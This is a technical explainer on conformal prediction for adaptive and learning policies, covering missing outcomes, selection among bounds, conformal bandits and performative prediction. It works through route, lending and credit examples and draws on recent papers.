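At the 0.1% floor, ordinary calibration covered only 42% of an action's outcomes, and the corrected methods were still far off target. The simple weighted quantile did better than the doubly robust rule at both low floors. It also did better when outcomes arrived late, with a gap of 0.038 at a delay of 1,000 episodes, compared with 0.137 for DR-OCP.

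Qiao and colleagues prove that, for informative bounds, the worst-case total regret is at least a constant divided by the coverage error, so halving the error doubles this minimum. If a single exploratory action could do unacceptable damage, a team has to get its evidence about that action elsewhere, such as from a simulator or a supervised trial.

### Outcomes that stay hidden

Sometimes the outcome of the chosen action is missing too. If it arrives at random with a known probability, the same weighting works. Zhao and colleagues introduced such a rule in 2024, dividing each update by the probability of seeing the outcome. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes the rule, and *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the rule's analysis to general losses. The long-run error still goes to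 zero as long as that probability is positive, but the bound on it loosens as outcomes become rarer.

A budget can also hide outcomes by cutting a run short. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) predicts an upper bound on the resources an agent's full run will need. If the budget runs out before the bound, nobody learns whether the full run would have exceeded it. The method therefore divides each observed miss by the probability that the budget reaches the bound. If the budget always ends below the bound, there are no observed misses to reweight, as with actions that a deterministic policy never takes.

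Weighting does not help when whether an outcome is observed depends on the outcome. Suppose an insurer handles every trip that costs more than the bound and reports only that the cost exceeded it. If the team leaves those trips out of its calibration data, the old policy's bound of 0.93 falls to 0.84 at the next calibration and 0.75 at the one after, and coverage drops from 90% to 81% and then 73%. Statisticians use the term semi-bandit feedback for data in which the learner sees the outcome only if it lies inside the prediction set.

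*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) records each missed score as if it lay exactly at the threshold. The method starts by including every outcome, can only tighten the threshold from there, and adds a safety margin for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − 2/T over T episodes, every set contains the best possible set for the coverage target. Because of the margin, a run with a 90% target and 10,000 episodes excludes nothing for the first 921. The larger problem for a learning policy is that the proof assumes independent episodes from one distribution. If the vehicle starts taking more fast trips and the threshold becomes too tight, the method cannot loosen it.

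*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops that assumption. It treats choosing among K candidate thresholds on a grid as a game against an environment that may react to earlier choices. If the prediction set contains the true outcome, the learner sees that outcome and can score every candidate. Otherwise, it learns that all stricter candidates would have missed too. After T rounds, the miss rate exceeds its target by at most an amount that shrinks roughly like √(K log K ÷ T). In the paper's ImageNet test, with 200 candidates, 50,000 images and a 15% target, this bound was too loose to be useful, because its main term alone allows about 36 extra percentage points of misses. The measured rate did approach the target, even when the scores changed over time.

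A learner that only needs long-run coverage can use less information. Ge and colleagues note that the version of adaptive conformal inference that moves the bound itself needs to know only whether the bound held, although in their experiments it was very sensitive to the scale of the scores and the step size. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) uses equally sparse information to also keep down the cost assigned to the sets. In one of its examples, a ride-sharing platform chooses which drivers to notify and observes only whether one of them took the request. The rule notifies everyone when its control parameter gets too high and nobody when it gets too low. Capping the parameter instead would break the telescoping sum, because the parameter would no longer reflect all past errors. The success rate reaches its target on any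 sequence, and if requests are independent draws from one distribution, the extra cost over the best policy grows only about as fast as √T.

No method can certify coverage on episodes with missing outcomes without an assumption about why those outcomes are missing. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) proves that this holds even when the learner sees the outcomes of similar units, such as other stocks, before each prediction. The paper's long-run guarantee assumes that outcomes go missing completely at random. An insurer that takes over only the expensive trips would violate this assumption.

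## What happens when the policy picks actions by their predicted cost bounds?

When a policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost bound, the actual cost can exceed that bound far too often, even if each action's bound is valid on its own. This happens because the policy is more likely to pick an action when its bound is too low by mistake.

Suppose every action costs exactly 4. In each episode, each action's upper bound is 5 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Each bound therefore holds with probability 90%, but if the policy picks the action with the lowest bound, the cost exceeds that bound whenever at least one action's bound is 2. This happens in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of episodes with two actions and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% with ten.

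The size of the effect depends on how much the errors overlap. If all ten bounds are wrong in the same episodes, the policy misses only 10% of the time. If exactly one of the ten is wrong in each episode, the policy misses every time, even though each bound still holds in 90% of episodes.

The effect can also lead to worse decisions. If we add an eleventh action that costs 3 and always has a bound of 3, the policy should always take it. But in 65% of episodes, a false bound of 2 leads the policy to choose an action that costs 4, which raises the average cost from 3 to 3.65. Propensity weighting does not help, because it corrects each action's bound separately, and each is already valid on its own.

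### Bounds that hold for all actions at once

If each of ten bounds misses with probability at most 1%, the probability that any of them misses is at most 10%, however their errors depend on each other. The policy can therefore use the bounds to choose an action in any way, and the chosen action's bound will still miss with probability at most 10%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, reduces the miss rate in the example from 65% to 9.6%. The 1% must be a counterfactual miss rate, meaning the rate at which a bound would miss if its action were taken, whether or not the policy chooses it.

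| Actions | Miss rate of the lowest bound if each is set at 10% | Miss rate each bound needs for 10% overall | Fewest calibration episodes per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 5% | 19 |
| 5 | 41% | 2% | 49 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 99 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.5% | 199 |

Maintaining coverage then requires wider bounds and more data. A typical log of 99 trips on the two routes has only ten fast ones, but even two actions require 19.

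The correction can also be stricter than necessary. In the earlier example of ten policies with identical cost distributions, the lowest of the 90% bounds holds about 85% of the time. With 99% bounds, the lowest holds about 97% of the time.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation where selecting the narrower of two intervals is worthwhile, even though both must be widened to keep the coverage guarantee. The outcome was the absolute value of an input plus noise. One model predicted well for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. Setting both models' intervals at 97.5% and always taking the narrower one guarantees 95% coverage. Using either model alone at 95% gave intervals about 30% wider on average than this method.

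### Limiting how far the choice follows the bounds

The Bonferroni correction allows the choice to depend on the bounds completely. If the dependence is weaker, a smaller correction is enough. Hegazy and colleagues compare the choice with reference probabilities fixed before anyone sees the bounds. A random choice rule is stable if, whatever the bounds are, its probability of picking from any group of actions is at most e^η times the group's reference probability, plus a small constant τ. If each bound has a miss rate of at most α, the chosen bound then has a miss rate of at most

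αe^η + τ

When τ = 0, each action's contribution to the miss rate is at most e^η times what it would be if the choice of action ignored the bounds. A choice that ignores the bounds misses at most α of the time, so the overall miss rate is at most e^η α.

If a reference policy picks evenly among ten actions and the new policy can make each action at most twice as likely, no action can have a probability above 20%. The best rule under this cap, minimum stable expectation (MinSE), picks at random among the five actions with the lowest cost bounds. For an overall miss rate of 10%, each bound then needs a miss rate of 5% and 19 calibration episodes, compared with 1% and 99 episodes under Bonferroni's correction. If the policy can make each action up to ten times as likely, the cap has no effect, so MinSE always picks the action with the lowest bound and needs the same correction as Bonferroni's.

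In the opening example with ten actions, MinSE with a factor of 2 misses in almost exactly 20% of episodes, twice the 10% miss rate of each bound. Hegazy and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which independent coin flips decided whether each set contained every outcome or none. After the correction, coverage was almost exactly on target, especially with many sets. The correction is therefore still needed when errors are independent.

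The paper is about choosing among several prediction sets for one outcome, where a second-best choice only means a wider set. Its theorem also covers choosing actions, since the costs of all actions can be treated as a single outcome. But a vehicle that has to take its fifth-best route one time in five incurs higher actual costs.

Better reference probabilities reduce this penalty. If one route has a reference probability of 50%, a factor of 2 is enough to let the policy take it every time. A learning policy could use its previous version as the reference, as long as that version does not depend on the data used to compute the new bounds. With τ = 0, the condition then requires that no action become more than e^η times as likely as before, which is the earlier limit on the policy ratio.

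If all ten bounds are for the same action, for example because ten models predict its cost, the policy can combine them by majority vote, keeping every outcome that more than half of the sets contain. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this vote misses at most twice as often as each set is allowed to. With ten independent bounds that each fail 10% of the time, the vote fails 0.16% of the time. The guaranteed limit is still 20% because the errors could coincide.

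### Calibrating on the chosen action

A team can also freeze the choice rule, run it on new episodes, and record how far each cost exceeds the bound of the action taken. These excesses work as ordinary conformal scores because the same rule produced all the episodes. In the example with ten actions, the excess is 2 in 65% of episodes and −1 in the rest, so the 90% quantile is 2. Adding 2 to every bound raises 5 to 7 and 2 to 4, and the cost then never exceeds the chosen action's bound.

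Adding the same number to every bound does not change their ranking, so the policy makes the same choices as before. But if the team corrects each action separately or refits the bounds to the new episodes, the ranking can change. The recorded excesses then come from a rule that the policy no longer follows, and the guarantee no longer holds until the team freezes the new rule and calibrates again.

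Hegazy and colleagues prove a version of this method for choosing among models that predict the same outcome. The team can then compute every model's error on every past episode, so it needs no new episodes. But the choice rule must not depend on the calibration data, so they build it from a separate part of the log. They tested the method with a 90% coverage target on synthetic data with 400 calibration points and on three public datasets. Coverage stayed close to 90%, and the intervals were the shortest among the methods compared. The stable rules covered more than 90%. When they picked the model with the best average performance without any correction, coverage fell below the target on the synthetic data.

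### Comparing selected cases with selected cases

Prediction sets with 90% coverage over all cases can have much lower coverage on the few cases a policy acts on. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, therefore aim for selection-conditional coverage. This requires that, given that the rule selects a case, the prediction set for that case contains the outcome with at least the target probability.

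In drug-discovery data, Jin and Candès examined the drug candidates whose prediction sets contained only the label "active". More than 30% of these sets were wrong, although the miss rate over all candidates was set at 1%.

One remedy, joint Mondrian conformal inference (JOMI), changes the calibration set but keeps the miss rate the same. It swaps each calibration case with the selected case and reruns the selection rule. If the rule selects the calibration case in the test position, that case joins the reference set. JOMI then takes the conformal quantile of the reference set alone.

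Suppose a team has 99 logged fast trips and can send one of tomorrow's ten deliveries by the fast route. It picks the delivery with the lowest predicted cost. A logged trip joins the reference set if the team would have picked it in place of the chosen delivery, so its predicted cost must be below the second-lowest among the ten deliveries. On average, about 18 of the 99 trips qualify, which is enough for a 90% bound but not a 95% one.

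The guarantee is exact for any sample size, but it has two conditions. The logged cases must be exchangeable with the new ones before selection, which fails if the old policy took the fast route mainly on dry days. The selection rule also must not depend on the order of the calibration data. Rules based on preliminary conformal sets can satisfy this, so a team can use the method to recalibrate the trips whose first bounds looked attractive.

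### Selecting one case at a time

A learning policy decides on trips one after another, and its earlier decisions affect the later ones, so the order of the log matters. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, study rules that depend on the current case and on past yes-or-no selections, but not on past outcomes. They show that several ways of choosing the calibration cases are wrong:

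- Using the whole log fails because the current case passed a selection and the others did not.
- Keeping only the past cases that the current rule would select also fails, because those cases helped to shape the rule and the current case did not.
- Bao and colleagues proposed a stricter filter in 2024. It also requires that the rule in force when a past case arrived would have made the same decision about the current case.

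The third filter compares each past case with the current one, but not the past cases with each other. Suppose trips 1 and 2 both pass the filter for trip 3. If trips 1 and 3 swap places, trip 2 stays in the calibration set only if the rule at time 2 would have treated trip 1 as it treated trip 2. The filter doesn't check this. Reordering the data can therefore change the calibration set, so the rank argument no longer applies.

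Sale and Ramdas's correction, EXPRESS, keeps a past case only if every earlier rule would have made the same decision about it as about the current case. This restores exact coverage but can leave very few cases. In their simulation of a million runs, each with ten initial cases followed by 20 new ones, EXPRESS met the target miss rate of 40%, while the three filters above did not. But about 17.7% of the EXPRESS intervals were infinite, and this share kept growing in a longer simulation.

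One variant compares only the most recent cases. Another intersects the EXPRESS interval with one calibrated only on the initial cases, and splits the allowed miss rate between the two intervals. Both variants produced far fewer infinite intervals.

EXPRESS does not allow the selection rule to depend on past outcomes, so it excludes policies that learn from their costs. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) removes this limit by reordering the whole sequence instead of swapping pairs. The method draws random reorderings and keeps those in which the rule would select the final case. It then compares the actual final score with the final scores of these reorderings.

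Suppose the vehicle issues a bound only after a trip that cost less than 0.5, and three trips cost 0.3, 0.9 and 10 in some order. It issues a bound for the third trip only if the 0.3 trip comes second, which happens in two of the six orders. The third trip then costs 0.9 or 10, so only these two costs enter the comparison.

The guarantee is exact for any number of random reorderings, as long as the data are exchangeable. In experiments on drug-discovery data, Zheng and Jin found valid coverage under every selection rule they tried. But the method requires knowing what the rule would have done in each new order. If the vehicle would have taken another route under a different order, the log does not contain the cost of that trip. The method therefore suits problems where every outcome becomes visible, such as choosing among investments with public prices.

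### Long-run guarantees for selected cases

Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeability, and it can cover selected cases if the working level is updated only when the policy selects one. The earlier formula still holds, with the number of selections in place of the number of episodes. For example, with a step size of 0.005 and a 10% miscoverage target, if the vehicle takes a route on 1,000 of 10,000 trips, miscoverage on that route is guaranteed to be within 18.1 percentage points of the target, compared with 1.8 points over all 10,000 trips.

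If the level also updates on unselected cases, the errors can concentrate in the selected ones. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two-label classification, where the user acts only on sets that contain a single label. A set with both labels cannot miss, so all the misses fall on the cases the user acts on. If 10% of all sets miss and 40% contain a single label, 25% of the selected sets miss.

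OnlineSCI updates only on selected cases, with a step size that shrinks as selections accumulate. Its long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even if the prediction model keeps learning. If the data satisfy regularity conditions, such as independent draws from one distribution, the error rate for each selected case approaches the target. In a small illustration with 20 images and a 10% target, the method flagged eight as coming from a new class and was wrong about one of them. Three established testing methods flagged none. The sample is too small to confirm the 10% rate.

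A rule that selects actions using its own threshold can also permanently stop collecting the data that would update that threshold. Suppose the vehicle takes the fast route only while its bound is at most 1, and updates the bound only on those trips. After enough breakdowns the bound rises to 10, the vehicle stops taking the route, and the bound never changes again. The miss rate on selected trips satisfies its long-run guarantee, but the vehicle no longer learns about the route. For rules tied to the threshold, Humbert and colleagues' high-probability guarantee includes an extra failure probability, which they show is unavoidable.

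### Conformal bandits

In bandit problems, the actions are called arms, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. *Conformal Bandits* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) computes a conformal interval for each arm's next reward. Its policy picks the arm with the highest weighted average of the interval's two ends. If cost is the negative of reward and all the weight is on the lower end, the policy picks the arm with the lowest upper bound on cost.

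They state that each interval has its target coverage in every round, which requires exchangeable data. But they concede that choosing actions adaptively can break exchangeability, so in their experiments they add adaptive conformal inference, which guarantees coverage only in the long run.

Exchangeability can fail even when each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose the fast route has a 30% breakdown rate, and the vehicle keeps taking it until its first breakdown, then never takes it again. While the vehicle is still using the route, the log contains no breakdowns, so any finite bound from the log is below 1 and fails at least 30% of the time. After the vehicle stops using the route, the log contains exactly one breakdown, and the recorded breakdown rate averages about 52%. The bound is therefore too low while the policy uses the route and tends to be too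 high afterwards, when no new trips can correct it.

Cuonzo and Deliu simulated three arms, one slightly better than the others, with an 80% coverage target and 1,000 runs per setting. The intervals covered about 80% of the best arm's rewards and 86% to 89% of the others'. The extra coverage may come from bounds that stay too wide after the policy abandons an arm. Small samples also push conformal coverage above its target, and the simulation does not separate the two causes. The policies also found the best arm more often than UCB1, a standard upper-confidence-bound rule.

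Early rounds also have too little calibration data. Each arm starts with two rewards, one to fit the model and one to calibrate it. With one calibration score, a valid 80% interval is infinite. Using that score as the quantile gives a finite interval but guarantees only 50% coverage.

The reported coverage for each arm also averages over all rounds, including those in which the policy picked a different arm. It therefore does not measure how often the interval held when the policy picked that arm, and those are the rounds in which selecting by bounds lowers coverage. An inferior arm's interval with 88% coverage fails in 12% of rounds. If the policy picked the arm only in those rounds, the interval would fail every time the policy relied on it.

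## What if people or the environment respond to the policy?

Policy ratios and the weights for feedback shift are correct only if each action keeps leading to the same distribution of costs. This condition fails under performative shift, where deploying a model or policy changes how people or the environment respond.

Suppose traffic wears down the fast road, and its breakdown rate is 0.25 plus half the share of trips that use it. At the old share of 10%, the rate is 0.3, as before. A team that raises the share to 30% and reweights a long log expects breakdowns on 9% of trips and sets a 90% bound of 0.99. But the rate rises to 0.4, so 12% of trips break down and the bound holds only 87% of the time. The old log could not have shown this, because every trip in it was recorded before the extra wear.

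### From a model to the data it produces

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this feedback for predictive models. Their example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes those applicants more likely to default. Their central object is the distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The map is fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

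A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. These two models can be very different. Suppose the time saved on a fast trip is worth 3.8 units of cost, so the fast route is better as long as its breakdown rate is below 0.4. A policy that takes the fast route on 30% of trips is stable, because the breakdown rate is then exactly 0.4 and neither route is better, but it gains nothing over always being cautious. The optimal share of fast trips is 15%, which leaves the road in better condition and gains about 0.11 per trip.

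Retraining might not reach the stable share. Suppose the team inspects the road after each update and then sends every vehicle by the better route. With no fast trips, the rate is 0.25, so the team sends every vehicle by the fast road. The rate then rises to 0.75, the team sends them all back to the cautious road, and the cycle repeats.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the data distribution responds weakly enough to the model. They measure the response by its sensitivity ε, the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. The loss must also have curvature of at least γ in the parameters, and its gradient may change by at most β per unit of change in the data or the parameters. Each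 round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. If it is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to converge.

Suppose a lender predicts one default probability θ for all its customers. A higher prediction leads to higher interest rates, which make default more likely, so the true default probability is 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the lender starts with a prediction of 0 and repeatedly retrains with squared error and plenty of data, its predictions become 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, approaching the stable prediction of 0.6. The loop factor is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to 0.6.

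### A credit threshold

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study what conformal prediction can guarantee at a stable model. They define sensitivity with total variation instead of the earth mover's distance. A map from models to data distributions is L-sensitive if the total-variation distance between any two models' distributions is at most L times the distance between the models.

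In their example, a bank lends to applicants whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least θ. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants whose scores lie between the old and new values. If the density of scores is at most B, the data distribution moves by at most λB per unit of change in the threshold, so L = λB.

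With evenly spread scores and λ = 0.2, L is 0.2. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the decision for 10% of applicants and moves the distribution by at most 0.02. If 60% of applicants have scores between 0.5 and 0.6, the same change can move it by 0.12, so L is 1.2. The response is therefore strong when loans have a large effect or many applicants are close to the threshold.

### Coverage at a stable model

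The transfer theorem of Mahrous and Di Pietro concerns a model that is close to the stable one. The team freezes it, deploys it and calibrates on fresh data that it produces. The resulting prediction sets then cover outcomes at the stable model with probability at least

1 − α − L × (distance between the deployed and the stable model)

The proof has two steps:

1. The calibration data and a new outcome under the deployed model are independent draws from one distribution, so ordinary split conformal prediction covers the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α.
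2. When the stable model's data replace the deployed model's data, coverage falls by at most the total-variation distance between the two distributions. Sensitivity limits that distance to L times the distance between the models.

In the lending example with L = 0.2, a threshold within 0.05 of the stable one lowers coverage by at most one percentage point. The theorem assumes L is below 1. Neither step uses this assumption, but it matters for getting close to the stable model.

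### Why stronger feedback costs more data

Two lenders whose customers respond more strongly might face default probabilities of 0.05 + 0.9θ and 0.06 + 0.9θ. For any given prediction θ, their default rates differ by one percentage point, but their stable default rates are 50% and 60%. The feedback magnifies the difference by a factor of 1/(1 − L), which is 10 when L is 0.9.

To know the stable default rate to within two points, a team must therefore estimate the response to within 0.2 points. This takes 100 times as much data as it would without feedback, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size. Mahrous and Di Pietro use this argument to show that, for methods whose sets exclude some outcome often enough, the worst-case excess miss rate after n samples is at least of order 1/((1 − L)√n), up to logarithmic factors. The sample size needed for a given excess therefore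 grows like 1/(1 − L)². It is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9.

The better algorithm retrains for several rounds, discards the early models, averages the later ones and calibrates the average on fresh data. It achieves this rate if the loss has the curvature and smoothness described above and the loop factor is close to L. Another algorithm doesn't need those conditions and keeps only the last model, but with a penalty that can grow like 1/(1 − L)³.

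In simulations with normally distributed outcomes, the measured increase in required sample size at L = 0.7 was roughly 6 times instead of 11. Bringing the excess miss rate below 2 points took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 samples, which is about 200 without feedback and 1,290 at L = 0.7.

### The limit at a sensitivity of one

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee, for every environment with that sensitivity, both coverage at the stable model and sets that exclude anything. Their proof uses two environments for a lender that predicts a single default probability θ. In one, the true probability is θ + e for a small e, capped at 1 − e. In the other, it is θ − e, with a floor of e.

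The stable predictions are the ceiling and the floor. The only useful prediction set with 90% coverage contains "default" alone at the ceiling, where nearly everyone defaults, and "repayment" alone at the floor. But the default rates of the two environments differ by at most 2e, whatever the lender predicts. If e shrinks in proportion to 1/n, n observations are not enough to tell the environments apart, so a method that needs 90% coverage in both environments must return both outcomes.

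In a simulation of this construction with e = 0.5/n, the algorithm failed in every run with 5,000 or more samples, and more than 99.7% of its sets in those runs contained both outcomes. At 500 samples it failed in about 74% of runs, because e was large enough for it to identify the environment occasionally.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every environment with L above 1, but a method could still work for some of them. The theorem's hard case is also unusual. With 10,000 samples, e is 0.00005, and a lender who starts at a prediction of 0.5 and retrains on perfect data would need about 10,000 rounds to reach the stable point. At every prediction before that, the loss is within 0.0000000025 of the best possible on the current data, so the lender has no practical reason to retrain. The impossible task is therefore to give valid sets for a distant, exactly stable model when every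 model is already stable for practical purposes.

### What the threshold of one depends on

The value of L depends on how the team measures the distance between models. On a credit scale from 0 to 100, the same threshold change is numerically 100 times as large, so L falls from 1.2 to 0.012 even though the bank's customers respond as before.

Retraining can fail even when L is below 1. Suppose a team has three models, which predict a default probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. Predicting 0 makes everyone default, predicting 1 makes nobody default, and predicting 0.5 leads to defaults in half of all cases. The model that predicts 0.5 is stable, but if the team starts from 0, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If the distance between two models is the difference between their predictions, L is 1. Doubling all distances reduces L to 0.5, but retraining still alternates.

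This example contradicts the claim that the algorithm without curvature conditions reaches the stable model whenever L is below 1. The proof assumes that, far from the stable model, the excess loss falls by a constant amount in each round, which does not happen here. The loop factor avoids this problem because doubling the distances halves both the sensitivity and β and divides γ by 4. The factor therefore stays at 1, which correctly means that convergence is not assured.

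In the lender's case, with squared error and predictions that are themselves probabilities, L and the loop factor are equal. They differ in the paper's simulations with normal outcomes, where L is the change in the average outcome per unit change in the prediction. The sensitivity in total variation is only about 0.4 times that slope. At a slope of 1.5, the sensitivity would be 0.6, yet retraining would diverge. A team should therefore estimate how far the retrained model moves when it changes the deployed one slightly, rather than rely on L alone.

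### Before the model is stable

Each deployed model produces its own data, so fresh calibration gives it full coverage at once, however far it is from stable. The loss in the transfer theorem arises only if the team keeps these sets and the world moves on to the stable model's data. A similar loss occurs at every update if the team deploys a new model with sets calibrated under the previous one. For the lender whose default probability is 0.3 + 0.5θ, a 90% target gives these guarantees:

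| Prediction at calibration | Guaranteed coverage after the next update | Guaranteed coverage at the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 82.5% | 75% |
| 0.45 | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| 0.525 | 88.1% | 86.3% |

The early updates are the dangerous ones, because they are the largest. The theorem for the stable model promises nothing about them.

A slow response is harder to handle. The distribution map assumes that the world has finished reacting when calibration starts, but a road takes time to wear out. If the team raises the share of fast trips to 30% and calibrates in the first week, the breakdown rate is still near 0.3, so a bound of 0.99 looks right. As the road wears, coverage falls to 87%, although the policy has not changed again. Perdomo and colleagues do not include such effects of past deployments in their framework.

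### Credit scoring with simulated applicants

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their averaging algorithm on the public "Give Me Some Credit" dataset, with simulated applicants who manipulate their features in response to the model. As manipulation became stronger, the coverage of sets calibrated on the original data fell well below the 90% target. The averaging algorithm's coverage stayed close to the target at every strength, but its intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong.

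The experiment shows that old calibration data can mislead, but not how much of the improvement comes from reaching a stable model. The baseline neither retrained nor recalibrated, so fresh calibration alone might have recovered much of the coverage. The borrowers' response was also simulated.

### When no single stable model exists

Decisions that depend on a cutoff can make the distribution map jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. But a cutoff does not always make the map discontinuous. In the lending example, each applicant's risk jumps at the threshold, but the distribution changes smoothly because few applicants have exactly the same score.

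When the distribution map jumps, a stable model may not exist, but Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can still be stable. Any learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero produces such a mixture if the team draws a model at random from all the models it has deployed. This holds for every distribution map. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they reduce the number of deployments needed from a power of 1/ε to about d log(1/ε), where ε is now the tolerated instability and d is the number of parameters. If the loop factor is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, the average of the models in this mixture is itself stable.

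A team could freeze such a mixture and calibrate on episodes from it. The sets would then have 90% coverage on average over the random choice of model, but coverage for one model in the mixture could be much lower.

### Performative risk control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, do not look for a stable model. They keep the prediction model fixed and adjust a single threshold λ, where a higher value means more caution. The procedure starts at a safe threshold with zero loss and becomes less cautious in steps. After each deployment, it chooses the lowest λ that satisfies

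measured loss at λ + sampling margin + τ × (old threshold − λ) ≤ limit

The procedure measures the loss on data collected under the old threshold. The last term, the performativity guard, leaves a margin for the response to the new threshold. The distribution of the loss must shift by at most a known amount per unit of change in the threshold, and τ must be at least that amount. The response then can't add more loss than the margin covers.

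On the two routes with the wearing road, the threshold can be the share of cautious trips and the limit a breakdown on 10% of all trips. An extra point of fast trips raises the breakdown rate on the fast road by half a point, so a guard of 0.5 is enough. With enough data to ignore the sampling margin, and inspections that reveal whether the fast road would have broken each vehicle, the steps are:

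| Deployment | Share of fast trips | Breakdown rate on the fast road | Breakdowns per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 31.7% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 20.4% | 35.2% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 36.9% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 37.6% | 9.5% |

The share of fast trips approaches 26.2%, where 10% of all trips break down. Without the guard, the team would see a 25% breakdown rate among fast trips and go straight to 40% fast trips. That rate would then rise to 45%, so 18% of all trips would break down.

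Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is within the limit at every deployment and the final loss is at most a chosen tolerance below that limit. The method does this by dividing δ over the largest possible number of deployments. The proof also requires the loss to change continuously with the threshold.

Another experiment used the "Give Me Some Credit" data. A model automatically accepted applicants with a low predicted risk and sent the rest to human review. Simulated applicants reduced their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic acceptance. The loss was the share of all applicants who were accepted automatically and later became seriously delinquent. The limit was 0.3, the tolerance was 0.082 and δ was 10%, with 2,000 samples per deployment.

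The measured sensitivity was at most 1.38. The method controlled the final loss for every guard above this value, and for guards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, which the theorem does not cover. A larger guard meant smaller steps and more deployments. The loss limit of 0.3 was lenient because half of the applicants in the balanced sample were delinquent, so the model could accept 60% of the delinquent applicants and still meet the limit.

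Another test limited the average of the worst 10% of losses. Averaging only the worst 10% magnifies the response tenfold, so a sensitivity of up to 0.205 required a guard of at least 2.05. With 10,000 samples per deployment, a limit of 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.12, the final risk was between the two bounds in every run.

The method requires the team to know a limit on the sensitivity before seeing the response, and to be able to calculate the loss that other thresholds would have produced. A vehicle that starts fully cautious learns nothing about the fast road without inspections or exploration. If the sample is too small for the chosen tolerance, the procedure returns the safe threshold. It also never moves back to a more cautious threshold, so it cannot adjust if the road later deteriorates for reasons unrelated to the policy.

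### Which guarantee to use

| | Coverage at a stable model | Performative risk control |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity controlled | probability that a set contains the outcome | average loss |
| Where it holds | at the stable model | at every deployment, with high probability |
| Strength of response allowed | weak enough for retraining to settle | any strength with a known limit |
| What changes | the whole model | one threshold |
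| Uninformative result | a set with every outcome | the safe threshold |

Li and colleagues allow the decision to be a prediction set and the loss to be 1 when the set misses, so the average loss is the miss rate. Controlling that loss would therefore control coverage, although Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that controlling an average loss does not give coverage in general. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes continuity and this loss jumps, but they state that the proof extends to limited jumps.

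Performative risk control is better suited to a team that has a safe fallback policy and must stay within a limit while it experiments. It can tolerate a sensitivity above 1. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method may keep the safe threshold and does not have to describe a distant stable model. Coverage at a stable model is more useful for planning, such as predicting how reliable a system will be once retraining no longer changes it.

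Some robotics methods also protect each update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* adds a margin for how pedestrians react, and it needs a starting radius that is already safe. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this idea to teams of robots, whose errors depend on each other. They treat a whole mission as one data point, so the robots within it need not be independent. The requirement can be that four out of five robots stay within their error bounds throughout the mission. Each update's margin covers its effect on the whole team.

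*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) presents a method that recalibrates repeatedly as other agents respond, but its safety guarantee applies only after the process converges, which is not assured. In one two-agent simulation, ordinary conformal prediction led to a deadlock that the iterative method avoided.

### Policies that act over many steps

The transfer theorem also applies to policies that take many actions per episode, if each whole trajectory counts as one data point. The distance between the old and new trajectory distributions can then grow with episode length. If an update changes the distribution of what happens next by at most 0.001 at each step, the distributions of 100-step trajectories can differ by up to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. A 90% bound could then lose up to 9.5 points of coverage.

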